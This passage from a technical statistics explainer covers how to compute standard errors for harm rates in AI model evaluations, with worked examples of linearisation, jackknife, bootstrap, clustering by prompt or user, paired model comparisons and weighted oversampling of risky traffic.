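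The formula accounts for correlation by adding values within each unit before squaring, so ρ and the design effect do not appear in it. Ten harmful responses from one conversation therefore add about ten times as much to the variance as they would if spread over ten conversations. The z values already reflect unequal weights and conversation lengths, so these need no special treatment. Subtracting z̄_h removes differences between strata, which do not add to the error.

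### Six conversations by hand

Suppose a developer draws six conversations at random from a large log, with equal weights and no strata, and a judge labels every response. Six of the 60 responses are harmful, so the harm rate is 10%. Because the weights are equal, the calculation is easiest if the division by 60 is left until the end.

| Conversation | Responses | Harmful | Expected at 10% | Harmful minus expected | Squared |
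|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.16 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.00 |
| E | 20 | 0 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 4.00 |
| F | 20 | 5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 9.00 |
| Total | 60 | 6 | 6.0 | 0 | 14.56 |

The differences add up to zero because p̂ solves the equation, so there is no mean to subtract. Multiplying 14.56 by 6/5 gives 17.47. The square root of that is 4.18, and dividing by 60 gives a standard error of 0.0697, or 7.0 percentage points.

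The iid formula gives √(0.1 × 0.9/60), or 3.9 points. The estimated design effect is therefore about 3.2, so the 60 responses give about as much precision as 19 independent ones. Conversation F accounts for 62% of the sum of squares. Conversation E contributes the second-largest share, even though all 20 of its responses were harmless, because that many harmless responses noticeably lower the rate.

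Small changes to the design change the standard error. If the developer had drawn users rather than conversations, and C and F belonged to the same user, their differences would combine into a single value of 3.6. The five users would then give a standard error of 7.9 points. If instead a classifier had put C, D and F in one stratum and A, B and E in another, and the developer had sampled both strata at the same rate, the standard error would be 6.5 points. The labels are identical in all three calculations, so computing a standard error requires a table that lists the primary sampling unit and stratum along with each label, plus the weight if the weights vary.

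Dividing by the sample's own total, as the ratio does, lowers the standard error for these data. Suppose the log averages exactly ten responses per conversation, and the developer divides by that known figure instead. The estimate is still 10%, but its standard error rises to 8.2 points, because the method no longer adjusts for the length of the sampled conversations.

Six conversations are far too few for a trustworthy interval, and the lower limit of 10% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is below zero. The standard error of the estimated total number of responses is 33% of the estimate, so treating the denominator as fixed is a rough approximation here. With 600 similar conversations, that standard error would be about 3% of the estimate.

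### What the formula assumes

The formula treats the primary sampling units in each stratum as independent draws with replacement, so the same conversation could be drawn twice. Developers draw without replacement, so the formula slightly overstates the standard error. For a simple random draw within each stratum, the exact correction multiplies the stratum's contribution to the variance by 1 − f_h, where f_h is the fraction of its units in the sample. In the example log from the first section, the developer drew 1,000 of the 20,000 flagged conversations, so the correction would reduce that stratum's contribution by 5%. It would make almost no difference for the unflagged conversations.

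Leaving out the correction is therefore cautious, and it also lets the developer ignore later stages of sampling. If the judge labels only five randomly chosen responses from each long conversation, with weights adjusted to match, the extra noise makes the z values more variable, so v already includes it. In *Accounting for Multi-stage Sample Designs in Complex Sample Variance Estimation*, West tested the shortcut on a US family survey of 7,356 women, first using only the units drawn at the first stage, then adding the second stage and a first-stage sampling fraction of 1%. No standard error for the three questions tested changed by more than 0.15%.

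The shortcut works only if the developer identifies the first-stage units correctly. If the developer sampled users and then conversations from those users, they should enter the user as the cluster in the software. Entering the combination of user and conversation treats each conversation as a separate unit, which usually makes the standard error too small.

If the developer labels every conversation in the log, f_h is 1 and the corrected standard error is zero, which is appropriate when the rate describes only that log. When the rate is meant to describe the process that generated the log, Demnati and Rao add a term for the randomness of that process.

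Each stratum also needs at least two sampled units. With only one, n_h − 1 is zero and the data contain no information about variation within the stratum. This can easily happen to a developer who stratifies by topic, language and classifier score. By default, Stata then reports the standard error as missing, and its manual recommends moving the lone unit to another suitable stratum. One of Stata's automatic options treats the unit as if the developer had been certain to select it. The unit then adds nothing to the variance, so the standard error will be too small if the unit was a random draw. Merging similar strata is safer, because any difference between them then counts as sampling error.

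Finally, the method requires many primary sampling units, because it rests on a theorem about samples that grow without limit. Deville (1999), in *Variance estimation for complex statistics and estimators*, remarks that nobody can tell whether a real design has a number of strata "tending towards infinity". In practice, the theorem means that products of two small errors are small enough to ignore.

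SAS's *The SURVEYMEANS Procedure* sets the degrees of freedom for its t tests at the number of clusters minus the number of strata. The six conversations therefore give five degrees of freedom, even though the judge labelled 60 responses. This makes the multiplier for a 95% interval 2.57 instead of 1.96.

Taylor approximations may need larger samples to be accurate when the design is complicated. Wilson (1989), in *An Evaluation of Woodruff’s Technique for Variance Estimation in Educational Surveys*, tested one on medium-sized samples from five designs common in educational research. The approximation was reasonably accurate for the simplest design but became less so as clustering, stratification and weighting grew more pronounced. This result may be too pessimistic for harm rates, because Wilson studied path models, which are more complicated, but it is still relevant because samples of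 risky traffic often combine all three features.

### What was new in 1983

The six-conversation calculation can be done without Binder's paper. Woodruff (1971), of the US Census Bureau, worked through the same problem in *A Simple Method for Approximating the Variance of a Complicated Estimate*. The paper's example was the ratio of sales to inventory in a stratified sample of businesses. This ratio becomes a harm rate if conversations replace businesses, harmful responses replace sales, and all responses replace inventory.

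Woodruff described the Taylor approximation as well known. Textbooks applied it by calculating the variance of every estimated total and the covariance of every pair, then combining them. A ratio needs two variances and one covariance, but an estimate built from 20 totals needs 20 variances and 190 covariances. Woodruff reversed the order of addition by first combining all the variables for each sampled unit into one number, the z value, and then calculating a single variance from the z values.

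Woodruff presented the procedure as a generalisation of one that Nathan Keyfitz published in 1957 for particular estimates and designs, and noted that Leslie Kish had used the same principles in 1968. *Variance Estimation in Sample Surveys* (Kovar, Ghangurde and colleagues, 1985) cites a 1968 paper by Benjamin Tepping for the linearisation and credits Woodruff with the simplification.

Woodruff's procedure begins by writing the estimate as a function of totals, which is impossible for many estimates, including the coefficients of a logistic regression. According to Kott, Wayne Fuller introduced the standard survey approach for linear regression in 1975, and Binder extended it to regression models in general. Binder (1981) describes his results as particularly useful when "the parameter estimators cannot be defined explicitly".

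Suppose a developer wants to know whether long conversations are riskier than short ones on the same topic. A logistic regression models the probability of harm as f(x′b). Here x lists a response's characteristics, b lists the coefficients, and f is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The weighted coefficients solve

Σ w_k x_k [y_k − f(x_k′b)] = 0

No formula gives b directly, so a computer solves for it iteratively. Binder's method still works because it uses only the equation and its derivative. The developer calculates a score w_k x_k(y_k − f(x_k′b)) for each response, adds up the scores within each primary sampling unit, and applies the between-unit formula to the sums to get a matrix of variances and covariances. Multiplying this matrix on both sides by the inverse of the derivative matrix gives the variances of the coefficients.

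The six conversations provide a check. A logistic regression with no characteristics has one coefficient, the log odds of harm, which is ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.20. The derivative of the equation is −60 × 0.1 × 0.9, or −5.4, and the standard error of the score total is 4.18, as before. Dividing 4.18 by 5.4 gives a standard error of 0.77 for the log odds. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back to rates gives an interval of 2.4% to 34%. This interval stays above zero, but it has the same weakness as the earlier one because it also rests on only six units.

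The same scheme covers other estimates, such as harm rates corrected for the judge's errors, which a developer can define with a system of equations.

Kott objects to the usual interpretation of these regressions. In the tradition of Fuller and Binder, the target is the coefficients that the developer would get by fitting the model to the whole log, or their limit as the log grows. Kott argues that most analysts think they are estimating the parameters of a model that describes how the labels arise. Kott shows that the weighted equations and the sandwich formula remain useful under such a model, provided its errors are uncorrelated across primary sampling units. The dispute affects what a coefficient means more than how to compute its standard error. It matters little for a simple harm rate, since the share of harmful responses in a log is meaningful without any model.

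### Why there are several valid linearisations

Statisticians do not all derive the linearised value in the same way. Binder (1996), in *Linearization methods for single phase and two-phase samples*, offers what the paper calls a "cookbook" approach. Applied to the harm rate Ŷ/X̂, where Ŷ is the estimated number of harmful responses and X̂ the estimated number of all responses, it has four steps:

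1. Take the total differential of the estimate, which is (dŶ − p̂·dX̂)/X̂.
2. Replace each differential with the estimate's deviation from its true value, so that dŶ becomes Ŷ − Y and dX̂ becomes X̂ − X.
3. Collect the terms that contain the sampling weights. They form Σw_k u_k with u_k = (y_k − p̂)/X̂, and the recipe drops the remainder.
4. Insert u_k into the design's variance formula for a total.

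The older method first evaluates the derivatives at the true totals, then replaces the unknown quantities with estimates. For a harm rate, it gives the same answer as Binder's method if both totals are unknown. The two can differ when the developer knows X, the number of responses in the log, because the older method may then keep X in the denominator where Binder's method uses X̂.

Suppose the six conversations came from a log of 600, so each has a weight of 100 and the estimated number of responses is 6,000. If the log contains 7,000 responses, the older method can give a standard error of 6.0 points, whereas Binder's recipe still gives 7.0. Both methods are valid in large samples, since X̂ approaches X. The larger figure is more sensible here because the developer happened to draw shorter conversations than average, and so learned less about the rate than from a typical sample of six.

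Theory supports that preference. *Linearization Variance Estimators for Survey Data* (Demnati and Rao, 2004) cites a 1981 result by Richard Royall and William Cumberland on ratio estimates from simple random samples. They found that the commonly used linearised variance did not track how the true variance changes with the size of the units in the sample, while the jackknife variance and a linearised version of it did. Binder's method leads directly to the linearised jackknife variance.

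Demnati and Rao considered the recipe attractive but wanted a more rigorous and more widely applicable method. They treat the estimate as a function of the sampling weights and differentiate with respect to each weight. For a harm rate,

∂p̂/∂w_k = (y_k − p̂)/Σw

which is the same linearised value as before. This route involves no choice about where to put known totals, and the developer does not have to write the estimate as a function of totals first.

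The method of Demnati and Rao is more useful when the developer adjusts the weights after sampling. For example, the developer might rescale them so that each topic has its known share of the log, as in the post-stratification that Qiu applied to programming tasks. The adjusted weights depend on which conversations are in the sample, and a formula that treats them as fixed does not account for the gain in precision. Differentiating through the adjustment does account for it. The linearised value is then based on the difference between each label and the harm rate for its own topic instead of the overall rate, so differences between topics no longer inflate the standard error.

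Deville reaches similar results with the influence function, a tool from robust statistics that measures how an estimate responds to a small extra mass at one data point. Deville also states that a statistic can have more than one linearised variable, because the definition requires only that the weighted total of the linearised values have the same variance as the statistic in large samples.

The approach has limits even in large samples. Deville gives the example of a statistic that multiplies each unit's value by its estimated rank. The value multiplied by the rank seems a natural linearised variable, but it is "completely false" because the statistic contains a separate estimated quantity for every sampled unit. Inequality indexes also contain such quantities, so a developer who used a Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly harm is spread over users would need a formula derived for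 that index.

### Sandwich errors, the jackknife and the bootstrap

The clustered standard error that Miller recommends for evaluations is closely related to the linearised one. For an unweighted sample without strata, Miller's formula sums the differences from the mean within each cluster, squares these sums, adds the squares, divides by n² and takes the square root. For the six conversations, this gives √(14.56/3,600), or 6.4 points. The linearised figure is 7.0 only because its variance is multiplied by n_h/(n_h − 1), which is 1.2 here and would be 1.001 with 1,000 conversations.

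Econometricians call this estimate a cluster-robust sandwich error. They usually justify it with a model in which the clusters are independent, whereas Binder's argument relies on the developer's random selection of the clusters. The calculations differ when there are strata. Kott gives a version that does not subtract the stratum means, and shows that it is nearly unbiased if the scores average zero within each stratum. That condition fails for an overall harm rate when flagged traffic is riskier than the rest. The difference between strata is then included in the estimated error, so Kott's version tends to give too large a standard error.

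The jackknife avoids derivatives altogether. The developer leaves out one conversation at a time and recalculates the rate. With n conversations and no strata, the variance estimate is

v_J = [(n − 1)/n] · Σ (p̂₍₋ᵢ₎ − p̂)²

where p̂₍₋ᵢ₎ is the rate without conversation i. In the example, leaving out conversation F lowers the rate from 10% to 2.5%, and leaving out E raises it to 15%. The jackknife standard error is 8.5 points. It exceeds the linearised figure because removing a conversation also shrinks the denominator. Without F, the difference of 3.0 is divided by 40 responses instead of 60. If no conversation held more than a tiny share of the responses, the two denominators would be almost equal and so would the standard errors.

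The cluster bootstrap that Qiu applied to templates also has a survey version. Stata's manual describes it as drawing n_h − 1 units with replacement from each stratum, one fewer than the sample contains, and scaling up their weights to compensate. Drawing n_h units instead would make the variance of an estimated total too small by a factor of (n_h − 1)/n_h. This matters in small strata, since the factor is one half when a stratum has two units. The survey bootstrap gives a standard error of 6.8 points when computed over all possible draws of five from the six conversations.

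| Method | Standard error for the six conversations, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| iid formula | 3.9 |
| Cluster-robust sandwich, without the n/(n − 1) factor | 6.4 |
| Survey bootstrap, five draws | 6.8 |
| Linearised | 7.0 |
| Jackknife | 8.5 |

All four methods that account for the clusters give much larger standard errors than the iid formula. They differ from one another because the sample is tiny. About 13% of the bootstrap draws include neither C nor F, so their rate is zero, and no draw can produce a rate above 25%. A linear approximation cannot describe such a lopsided distribution well, and the bootstrap has only six conversations to resample.

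The methods should give nearly the same standard error for a harm rate if they all use the same strata and the sample has many primary sampling units, a small sampling fraction and no dominant unit. Theory supports this for several of them. Kovar and colleagues report that in 1981 Daniel Krewski and J.N.K. Rao proved linearisation, the jackknife and balanced repeated replication consistent for stratified multistage samples drawn with replacement. Balanced repeated replication recalculates the estimate on specially chosen half-samples and suits designs with two units per stratum. Rao and Jeff Wu later found that, for such designs, the jackknife matches linearisation even in a finer approximation, but balanced repeated replication does not.

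A stable standard error does not guarantee the best confidence-interval coverage. In a 1974 comparison by Kish and Martin Frankel, which Kovar and colleagues summarise, linearisation gave the most stable variance estimates, followed by the jackknife and then balanced repeated replication. The order was reversed for confidence intervals, because balanced repeated replication produced test statistics that followed the t distribution most closely.

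The jackknife also fails for some non-smooth statistics, such as the median. This does not affect a harm rate, but it would matter to a developer who reported the median severity score of harmful responses.

For an ordinary harm rate from a reasonably large sample, linearisation is probably the best default. It takes a single pass through the data, gives the same answer every time and handles weights, strata and clusters together. Resampling is more attractive when the estimate has several steps that are tedious to differentiate. It can also help protect privacy. Public survey files often include replicate weights, which are sets of adjusted weights prepared in advance for resampling, so that the publisher doesn't have to reveal which people belong to which cluster. If a developer published harm labels with replicate weights, outside researchers could compute valid standard errors without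 seeing which responses came from the same user.

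## Which sampling designs need it and which do not

The linearised formula gives a correct standard error only if the developer enters the units that the sampling procedure drew. Statistical software will accept any column as the cluster, even one that was not used in the sampling. Several common designs need no clustering, and for some of them a clustered standard error is much too large.

### Single responses drawn from a log

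If a developer draws 4,000 responses uniformly at random from a log of 10 million and has a judge label them, the iid standard error is correct for the harm rate in that log, even if each user's responses are very similar. Every pair of responses is equally likely to be sampled, whether or not both went to the same user. If the log contains 30,000 harmful responses, the number of them in the sample has the same distribution whether ten users received them all or 30,000 users received one each. OpenAI, for example, has used binomial errors with a uniform sample of turns.

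Clustering by user would make little difference here if the log covers 500,000 users, because only about 16 pairs among the 4,000 responses would share a user if all users were equally active. It matters more when the clusters are few and large. Suppose the log comes from 100 business customers of equal size, and that 5% of responses are harmful for ten of them and none are for the other 90. The overall harm rate is then 0.5%, and the sample contains about 40 responses per customer. The iid standard error is 0.11 percentage points, while clustering by customer gives about 0.19. The iid figure is correct for the rate in this log, and the clustered interval is about two thirds wider than it needs to be.

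### Why correlation does not settle the matter

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2023) that the need to cluster depends on how the researcher drew the sample and, in an experiment, assigned the treatment. Many analysts would choose the larger figure because the labels are plainly correlated within customers, but the paper calls this reasoning a misconception. If the researcher first picks some clusters and leaves others out, the standard error has to reflect the missing clusters. If the researcher picks individuals at random from the whole population, standard sampling theory requires no clustering for an average, even when outcomes within a cluster are strongly correlated.

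They also argue that clustering as a precaution can do harm. Their evidence comes mostly from regressions that estimate treatment effects, where clustering can make standard errors much too large. In a US census sample of 2.6 million people, they estimated how earnings vary with college attendance. Clustering by state made the standard error about 23 times the ordinary one, although every state was in the sample. An estimator they designed for this situation gave a standard error about three times the ordinary one.

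An earlier version of the paper, by Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), shows this with a simulation. The population had 10 million units in 100 clusters, and each sample took 1% of the units at random. The treatment effect was +1 in half of the clusters and −1 in the rest. Over 10,000 samples, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true average effect 95.0% of the time. The clustered intervals were about seven times as wide and contained it every time. If the population had instead consisted of 1,000 clusters, with 100 drawn at random before any units were sampled, the clustered intervals would have been correct.

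A sample from either population could look the same, so comparing the clustered and unclustered standard errors shows only how much clustering changes the standard error. The developer has to find out from the sampling procedure whether clustering is correct.

An experiment can require clustered standard errors even when the responses are drawn uniformly. Suppose a developer switches on a new safety filter for a random half of the users and then compares the harm rates of the two halves. The developer should cluster by user, because all of a user's responses get the same filter assignment.

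### Inference to future users

However, developers usually use a harm rate to support a claim about how the model will behave next month, with new users, rather than about last week's log. In the model-based tradition that Abadie and colleagues criticise, each imagined repetition of the study draws new cluster effects, so a random sample of individuals still needs clustered standard errors. Miller assumes an unseen super-population of test questions for a similar purpose.

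Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues for the wider target with a simple example. Two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, and each always gives the same answer to a given question. One gets 50 right and the other 52. The second model is certainly better on those questions, but we shouldn't expect its two-point lead to hold on a new set of 100. Wang accepts the narrower target when the questions themselves are the goal, as in a driving test with a published question list.

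The two sides are estimating different quantities, and each side's standard error is correct for the quantity it estimates. How much the choice matters depends on the clusters. If a log has 500,000 users with 20 responses each, accounting for chance in which users appear in it adds less than 1% to the variance of an estimate from 4,000 responses, even if all of a user's labels are identical. The developer can then ignore the dispute. With the 100 business customers, the standard error for a wider population of similar customers is 0.19 points, the same figure that was too large for the log alone.

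### Drawn prompts and fixed prompts

The same issue is more serious in test sets, because the developer often samples many responses to each prompt. If the developer draws many prompts independently and samples one response to each, the iid interval is right for the population of prompts, unless the developer drew templates and then wrote several variants of each.

With several responses per prompt, the verdict depends on whether the tested prompts are a sample or the whole target. Let a be the number of prompts tested, A the number in the population, and m the number of responses per prompt. A simplified form of the two-stage formula that Qiu uses gives the variance of the harm rate as approximately

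(1 − a/A) · Var(p_i)/a + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]/(a·m)

where p_i is again the probability that a response to prompt i is harmful. The first term comes from prompts that the developer did not test and vanishes when a equals A. The second comes from generation and remains whatever the target.

In the concentrated-harm example, 2% of prompts produce a harmful response half the time, and the developer samples ten responses to each of 400 prompts. The iid formula gives a standard error of 0.16 points regardless of the target.

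| Prompts in the target population | Correct standard error, in percentage points | Design effect | iid interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400, all tested | 0.11 | 0.5 | Too wide |
| 500 | 0.19 | 1.5 | Too narrow |
| 4,000 | 0.35 | 5.0 | Much too narrow |
| Unlimited | 0.37 | 5.5 | Much too narrow |

The same 4,000 labels have a design effect of about 5.5 if the prompts are a sample from an unlimited population, and the iid interval then covers the true rate about 60% of the time. If the prompts are the whole population, the design effect is about 0.5 and the coverage is about 99%. The iid interval has the right width when untested prompts make up 1/m of the population, where m is the number of outputs per prompt. Here that means testing 400 of 444 prompts.

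If the prompts are sampled from an unlimited population, the developer enters each prompt as a cluster. If they are a fixed set, the developer enters each prompt as a stratum and each response as its own primary sampling unit, so that the linearised formula excludes differences between prompts from the standard error. This requires at least two responses per prompt. With only one, the developer cannot estimate generation noise and can use the iid interval as a cautious substitute.

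When the prompt set is fixed and every prompt gets the same number of responses, the design effect is 1 − ρ, regardless of that number. If ρ is about 0.8 for harm labels, as Larsen's refusal data suggest, the iid confidence interval is more than twice as wide as necessary.

A clustered sample can be more precise than a simple random one if it includes most of the clusters. Only ten repositories in SWE-bench Verified have at least five tasks. When Qiu drew eight of the ten and took five tasks from each, the standard deviation of the score was 0.96 times that of 40 tasks drawn at random. Testing eight of the ten repositories removes 80% of the between-repository variance term, whereas the mix of repositories can vary in a random draw of tasks.

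Published evaluations don't always make clear whether their scores are meant to describe only the scenarios tested or scenarios of that kind in general. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) put 225 short scenarios about cultural values to 20 models, in most cases 30 times each at temperature 0. They calculate that treating the resulting 6,750 answers as independent would make the standard error about 5.5 times too small, and they use the scenario as the unit of analysis. That is sensible if the scores are meant to describe such scenarios in general. However, the 225 scenarios are not a random sample, because they were written to fill every combination of seven themes, four decision roles and eight values. For a model's score on exactly these scenarios, the near-identical repeats imply a standard error close to zero, and an interval that treats the answers as independent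 would be far too wide.

The choice of resampling unit sometimes makes little difference to the standard error. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) compares two ways of resampling MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, as part of a score that combines several benchmarks. Resampling whole subjects instead of single questions raised one standard error from 0.00402 to 0.00414. According to the paper, this changes the population the standard error refers to but does not imply that the 57 subjects are a random sample of human knowledge.

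Testers write red-team prompts rather than draw them from a list, so a clustered standard error for these prompts relies on the assumption that another team would have written a comparable set. It would help to state that assumption in the report. If it seems too strong, the developer can still report the rate for the fixed set and say that it covers only those prompts.

### Unequal chances of selection

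When some responses are more likely to be selected than others, the iid interval is centred on the wrong value. In the earlier example with a useful classifier, the harm rate in the log is about 0.15%, but the unweighted share of harmful responses among the 2,000 sampled would be about 5%, with an iid interval of roughly 4% to 6%. Adjusting the standard error cannot correct this. According to Stata's survey manual, the weights are needed to get the estimate right, and the weights, clusters and strata are all needed to get its standard error right.

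Unequal chances of selection can also arise by accident. If a developer draws conversations at random and labels one random response from each, a response in a 20-response conversation is one-tenth as likely to be chosen as one in a two-response conversation, though the developer may think of this as a simple random sample. In the six conversations from the previous section, the unweighted estimate would average 8.3%, while the actual harm rate per response is 10%. Weighting each response by the number of responses in its conversation corrects this.

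Even with the right weights, an iid standard error can be too large or too small, because unequal weights can raise or lower the variance. The spread across repeated model runs cannot replace an estimate of sampling error either. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), which evaluates language models on a weighted subsample of a money-laundering benchmark, reports both the spread across five runs and the error from subsampling, and neither was consistently larger. It calculates the sampling errors with the five sets of predictions held fixed, so they do not account for how a sixth run might differ.

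### Equal clusters and known strata

Some clustered samples need a clustered standard error but no linearisation. Suppose a tenth of the prompts in the target population concern one topic. The developer draws 40 prompts from that topic and 360 from the rest, and takes ten responses to each. The estimated harm rate is

p̂ = Σ_h W_h ȳ_h

where W_h is the known share of the population in stratum h and ȳ_h is the average label in the sample from that stratum. Nothing in the denominator varies from sample to sample, so the estimate is an ordinary weighted sum. If the population of prompts is large, its variance is estimated by

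Σ_h W_h² s_h²/n_h

where s_h² is the sample variance of the prompts' average labels and n_h is the number of prompts drawn. The linearised formula reduces to this expression term by term. There is no Taylor approximation to worry about, although a 95% interval still relies on the estimate being roughly normal.

If all the risky prompts in the concentrated-harm example belonged to a single topic, this design would give a standard error of 0.34 points, slightly smaller than the 0.37 without strata. The iid figure of 0.16 would still be much too small.

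### Varying lengths and subgroups

A sample of whole conversations needs linearisation because the conversations differ in length. Ignoring the clusters usually makes the confidence interval too narrow, as it did for the six conversations.

Subgroup rates need linearisation too, even if every conversation has the same length. A developer might want the harm rate for medical questions from a sample of all conversations. The number of medical responses in the sample is a matter of chance, so the rate is a ratio of two random totals. Let d_k be 1 for a medical response and 0 for any other, and let p̂_d be the estimated harm rate among medical responses. The contribution of each conversation is then

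z_hi = Σ w_k d_k (y_k − p̂_d) / Σ w_k d_k

with the upper sum over that conversation and the lower one over the whole sample. A conversation with no medical response has a z value of zero, but it still counts towards n_h and the stratum mean.

Lumley (2024), in *Estimates in subpopulations*, a guide to the survey package for R, warns that deleting the non-medical conversations before the analysis gives the right estimate but the wrong standard error. This happens because, as Stata's manual explains, the variance describes how results would differ between samples collected under the same design, and another sample would contain a different number of medical conversations.

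The shortcut can fail badly in extreme cases. In one example, a developer draws 100 conversations from free accounts and 100 from paid accounts, with equal weights and one response each. Ten of the free conversations are medical, and all ten responses are harmful. Forty of the paid conversations are medical, and none of the responses is harmful. The estimated harm rate for medical responses is 10 out of 50, or 20%. If the developer deletes the non-medical conversations, no variation remains within either stratum, and the software gives a standard error of zero. With all 200 conversations in the calculation, the standard error is 5.2 points, because another sample could easily have contained seven or 13 medical conversations from free accounts. The iid formula gives 5.7 points.

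Without strata, deleting the conversations outside a subgroup hardly changes the standard error of the subgroup's rate. If 40 of 1,000 sampled conversations are medical, deleting the other 960 raises the standard error by about 1%. According to *Subsets and subpopulations in complex survey designs*, deletion is also harmless when the subgroup consists of whole strata or when every cluster contains at least one member of it. Keeping the full sample works in all these cases, so there is little reason to delete anything.

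### Two models on the same prompts

Shared prompts make a single harm rate less precise, but they often make the difference between two models more precise. If both models respond to the same n prompts, Miller's formula for the variance of the difference is the sum of the two separate variances minus

2·Cov(x_A, x_B)/n

where x_A and x_B are the two models' expected scores on a prompt. The more the models agree about which prompts are hard, or which ones elicit harm, the more of the prompt-to-prompt variation cancels. If the two models' scores vary equally and contain no generation noise, a correlation of 0.5 between them halves the variance of the difference.

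Suppose model A is the model in the concentrated-harm example, and model B produces harm on the same 2% of prompts but only 40% of the time. Their harm rates are 1% and 0.8%. The developer averages each model's ten labels for each prompt, subtracts one average from the other, and calculates the standard error of the mean of the 400 differences, which is about 0.17 percentage points. Combining the two models' iid standard errors as if the samples were independent gives 0.21, which is somewhat too large. Combining their clustered standard errors in the same way gives 0.47, which is much too large, even though each is correct for its own model.

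The benefit depends on the overlap. If B's risky prompts were a different 2%, the correct standard error would be 0.48 points, and the iid figure of 0.21 would be much too small. This could happen if a developer trained the new version specifically to refuse the prompts on which the old one failed. Working with the difference for each prompt handles both situations, so the developer does not need to know the overlap in advance.

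Pairing also changes how many responses per prompt are worth collecting. Going from 10 to 50 responses lowers model A's standard error only from 0.37 to 0.35 points, but lowers the standard error of the difference between A and the overlapping model B from 0.17 to 0.10. Wang found the same pattern on real benchmarks, where generation noise typically exceeds the variation between questions once models are paired. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing cut the standard error of a typical difference from 6 points to 4, and averaging over repeated answers cut it to 1 or 2.

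Żatuchin's study of when models recommend a named person contains both kinds of comparison. Żatuchin argues that applying the design effect of 5.90 to a comparison of models would correct it in the wrong direction, because all four models answered all 120 prompts and each prompt therefore acts as a block in which they are compared under equal conditions. Żatuchin instead shuffled the outcomes within each prompt 20,000 times to see how large the differences between models would be by chance. None of the shuffles produced differences as large as those observed. A second test, also within prompts, distinguished every pair of models except the top two, Grok at 38.0% and Perplexity at 34.0%.

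A comparison of languages in the same data did need the correction. Nine English prompts had exact translations, and the models named a person in 36.7% of the English responses and 15.6% of the translated ones. Treating the 360 responses as independent gave a p-value of about 0.000007. Correcting for clustering raised it to 0.074, because each prompt exists in only one language and the comparison is based on only nine pairs of prompts.

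Shuffling within prompts tests whether the models behave differently on those 120 prompts. Estimating the average gap on new prompts also requires accounting for how much the gap varies from prompt to prompt. The standard error of the per-prompt differences includes this variation. NIST reports, for example, that some pairs of models differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population of similar questions.

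Outsiders can pair results only if developers publish them prompt by prompt. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the published MMLU scores of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacently ranked models were not statistically significant. Only the overall scores were public, so Chandrahas had to treat the models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. A paired test might have found more of the gaps significant. Outsiders comparing harm rates published only as percentages would face the same limitation.

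### Verdicts by design

The last column of the table describes the textbook interval that ignores weights, clusters, strata and pairing.

| Design | Target | Right standard error | iid interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single responses drawn uniformly from a log | That log | iid | Correct |
| Single responses drawn uniformly from a log | Future users of the same kind | Clustered by user | Nearly correct with many small users, too narrow with a few large ones |
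| One response to each of many randomly drawn prompts | The population of prompts | iid | Correct |
| Several responses to each randomly drawn prompt | A large population of prompts | Clustered by prompt | Too narrow |
| Several responses to each prompt in a fixed set | That set | Prompts as strata | Too wide |
| Unequal inclusion probabilities | The log | Weighted, using the design's strata and clusters | Usually in the wrong place, and its width can err either way |
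| Equal-sized clusters from strata of known size | The population | Ordinary stratified cluster formula | Usually too narrow |
| Whole conversations of varying length | The log | Linearised | Usually too narrow |
| A subgroup within a clustered or stratified sample | The subgroup in the log | Linearised, keeping every sampled cluster | Can err either way |
| Two models with several responses to each drawn prompt | The difference on a large population of prompts | Standard error of the per-prompt differences | Too wide if harm overlaps strongly, too narrow if it does not |

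## Sampling risky traffic more often and weighting it back

In a uniform sample, almost all the labeled responses are harmless. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a developer who draws 4,000 responses at random will find about four harmful ones. The relative precision of the estimate depends mostly on that count. With x independent harmful responses, the standard error is about 1/√x of the estimate, or 50% when x is four.

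Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, describes how Google measures the share of YouTube videos that break the site's rules. Liu says that a relative error of at most 20% requires roughly 100 positive labels. This agrees with the usual 95% interval, since 1.96/√100 is 19.6%. If 0.1% of responses are harmful, a uniform sample would need 100,000 labels to find 100 harmful ones, and at 0.01% it would need a million.

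Cheap model judges have made large uniform samples more practical. OpenAI used a judge based on GPT-5 Thinking to grade new responses to about 100,000 random conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It compared the results with production rates based on at least about 200,000 conversations per model. But even 200,000 random conversations would contain only about 20 cases of a harm that occurs in one conversation in 10,000, so the 95% confidence interval would extend about 44% above and below the estimate.

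The alternative is to label more of the traffic that a classifier scores as risky. The developer can sort conversations into strata by score and sample the risky strata more heavily, or give each conversation its own chance of selection. Either way, the developer corrects for the imbalance by weighting each sampled response by 1/π, where π is its probability of inclusion. Over repeated sampling, the response appears in a fraction π of the samples and counts 1/π times in each of those, so it counts once on average.

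*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) estimates how many "skills" have security vulnerabilities. Skills are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that people install in AI agents. Skills with scripts made up 11.5% of the population but 40% of the sample, so each received a relative weight of 0.115/0.40, or 0.29. Skills without scripts each received 1.48. These weights, and similar ones for the two marketplaces, lowered the estimated share of vulnerable skills from 38.7% to 27.3%.

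A poor classifier can make a stratified estimate less precise but cannot bias it, because the label comes from a human reviewer (*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, 2023). The loss of precision can be large. With a useless classifier, the heavy oversampling in the example log nearly halved the effective sample size.

Every response needs some chance of selection. In *Who's in Charge?*, a small model screened out conversations that seemed unlikely to disempower the user, and a larger model classified the rest. The screener excluded 11.7% of the conversations that the larger model rated as having moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Weighting cannot correct for conversations that had no chance of entering the sample, so a rate that treated all excluded conversations as harmless would be about 12% too low. Labelling a small random sample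 of the excluded conversations would remove this bias.

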